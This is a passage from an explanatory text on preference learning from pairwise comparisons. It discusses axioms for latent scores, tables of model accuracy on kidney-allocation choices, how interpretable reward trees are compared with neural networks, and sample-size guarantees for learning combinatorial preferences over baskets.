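- **Complementarity:** the order in which the options appear makes no difference.
- **Weak transitivity:** the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C determine the probability of choosing A over C.
- **Codomain span:** for any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there is an alternative against which the person would choose the option with that probability.
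- **Noninteractive compositionality:** the effects of changing two features separately determine the effect of changing both.
- **Conditionally interactive compositionality:** the previous axiom holds as long as the context stays fixed.

The first three axioms imply that each option has a single latent score. Adding the fourth makes that score a sum of one curve per feature, which is the additive model with value functions from the last section. Replacing the fourth axiom with the fifth lets the context change the other curves, which gives a GAI model where every group includes the context.

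The first three axioms of Cousins and colleagues together imply a latent score, so their model can't represent preferences that form a cycle. They emphasize that their axioms are weaker than those of classical choice theory, and that weak transitivity on its own doesn't assume a latent score.

The researchers tested the model on the kidney choices of 15 people from one study and 40 from another, which Boerstler and colleagues had collected. They also simulated five decision-makers with known rules, who made 1,000 comparisons each. They fitted a separate model to each person using 70% of that person's choices and measured how many of the rest it predicted.

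| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rule for each feature | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Smooth curve for each feature | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Single decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the new model did about as well as a weighted sum. It had a clearer advantage for the simulated decision-makers, but the researchers had given them rules, such as thresholds, that a weighted sum can't represent. These results give little reason to switch models if the only aim is to predict this kind of choice.

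The learned rules can still be more informative about a person. In the model learned for one participant, extra years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents, and the first dependent mattered much more than the second. This model predicted 78% of the participant's choices, compared with 76% for the weighted sum. A weighted sum can't represent either pattern, so a participant checking the model would learn less from the weights.

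A good fit doesn't show that people think this way, because different processes can lead to the same choices. One simulated decision-maker gave a point to whichever patient would gain more years of life, however small the difference. Points assigned to each patient separately can't reproduce this rule exactly. If 10 years beats 5 by one point and 15 beats 10 by one point, then 15 has to beat 5 by two, but the rule gives it only one. The model was still among the most accurate for the simulated choices. Cousins and colleagues also say that user studies are needed to find out whether people understand and trust the learned models.

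### What neural networks make possible

All the models described so far need a list of attributes. A neural reward model can work directly from the text of a response, and a large enough network can approximate almost any interaction between its inputs. This makes neural networks suitable for judging chatbot responses, since nobody could list in advance everything that makes a response good. But this flexibility doesn't guarantee better predictions. In the kidney studies, which used only a few features, the neural network was slightly less accurate than the weighted sum.

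The main disadvantage of a network is that people can't easily inspect what it has learned. Its score depends on many internal weights, and a single weight usually has no meaning a person could check. Cousins and colleagues note that a network may learn someone's threshold rule without making it visible. In Bewley and Lecue's car task, the researchers could see from the tree that it penalized leaving the strip. With a network, they would have had to guess the problem from the car's behavior and test the guess with new examples.

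Developers can test a network on edited responses, like the medical answers in the last section, but this finds only the problems they think to look for. Reward trees are easier to inspect than networks only if they are small and their tests use meaningful measurements. Position and speed are easy to understand, but no equally simple measurement shows whether an essay explains its topic clearly.

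### Which preferences can be learned from comparisons

Some preferences are too complicated to learn from any practical number of answers. *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons* (Balcan, Vitercik and White, 2016) studies preferences between bundles, such as baskets of products. Just 20 products can form more than a million different baskets, so a program has to generalize from a small sample.

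In their setting, the program gets a random sample of baskets and is told, always correctly, which of any two the person values more. It then has to predict the person's choice between new random baskets with only a small chance of error. For some preferences, it can guarantee this only when one basket is worth at least α times as much as the other. The table gives the guarantees for n products.

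| Preference | α | Sample size grows roughly with |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the products' values | 1 | n |
| Interactions among at most k products | 1 | nᵏ |
| Diminishing returns with curvature κ | the smaller of √n and 1/(1 − κ) | n |
| Any diminishing returns | √n | n |

When α is 1, the guarantee covers all pairs, however close in value. It applies to a stamp collector who values complete sets, as long as no set contains more than k stamps. But the sample size grows quickly with k. For 20 products, nᵏ is 400 when k is 2 and 8,000 when k is 3, although these figures show only the rate of growth.

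Diminishing returns mean that a product adds less value to a basket that already contains more. For example, a bottle of juice is worth less to someone who already has lemonade. Curvature measures how far such a preference is from a simple sum of the products' values, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 products, α is 2 if the curvature is 0.5 and 10 if the curvature has no limit. When α is 10, the guarantee doesn't cover a choice between two baskets even if one is worth nine times as much as the other.

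Even for these preferences, the method uses weighted sums. The program ranks some of the sampled baskets and uses them as landmarks. For each pair of landmarks, it looks for a weighted sum and a threshold that separate the baskets below the lower landmark from those above the higher one. To compare two new baskets, it looks for one of these sums that puts them on opposite sides of its threshold. Each sum only has to work for one part of the scale, so together they can represent preferences that a single sum can't.

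A better method could improve the guarantee for diminishing returns only slightly. Balcan and colleagues prove that no program using a practical number of comparisons can reduce α much below the cube root of n. They construct preferences in which each of a huge number of baskets has either a high or a low value, independently of the others. Answers about the sampled baskets then contain no information about the rest, so the program can only guess their values. These preferences are a worst case, and real shoppers' preferences are probably much more regular.

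Replacing the comparisons with ratings wouldn't remove this limit. Balcan and Harvey had already proved a similar limit for programs that see the exact value of every sampled basket, and no known method that uses exact values achieves a better factor than √n either. The difficulty comes from the structure of the preferences, so an analyst can make the problem easier by learning which products affect one another's value, for example by asking whether someone who has lemonade would still want juice.

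The format of the answers also limits what a model can learn. Even if a program can predict nearly all of a person's choices between baskets, it can't determine whether the better one is worth buying unless buying nothing was one of the options.
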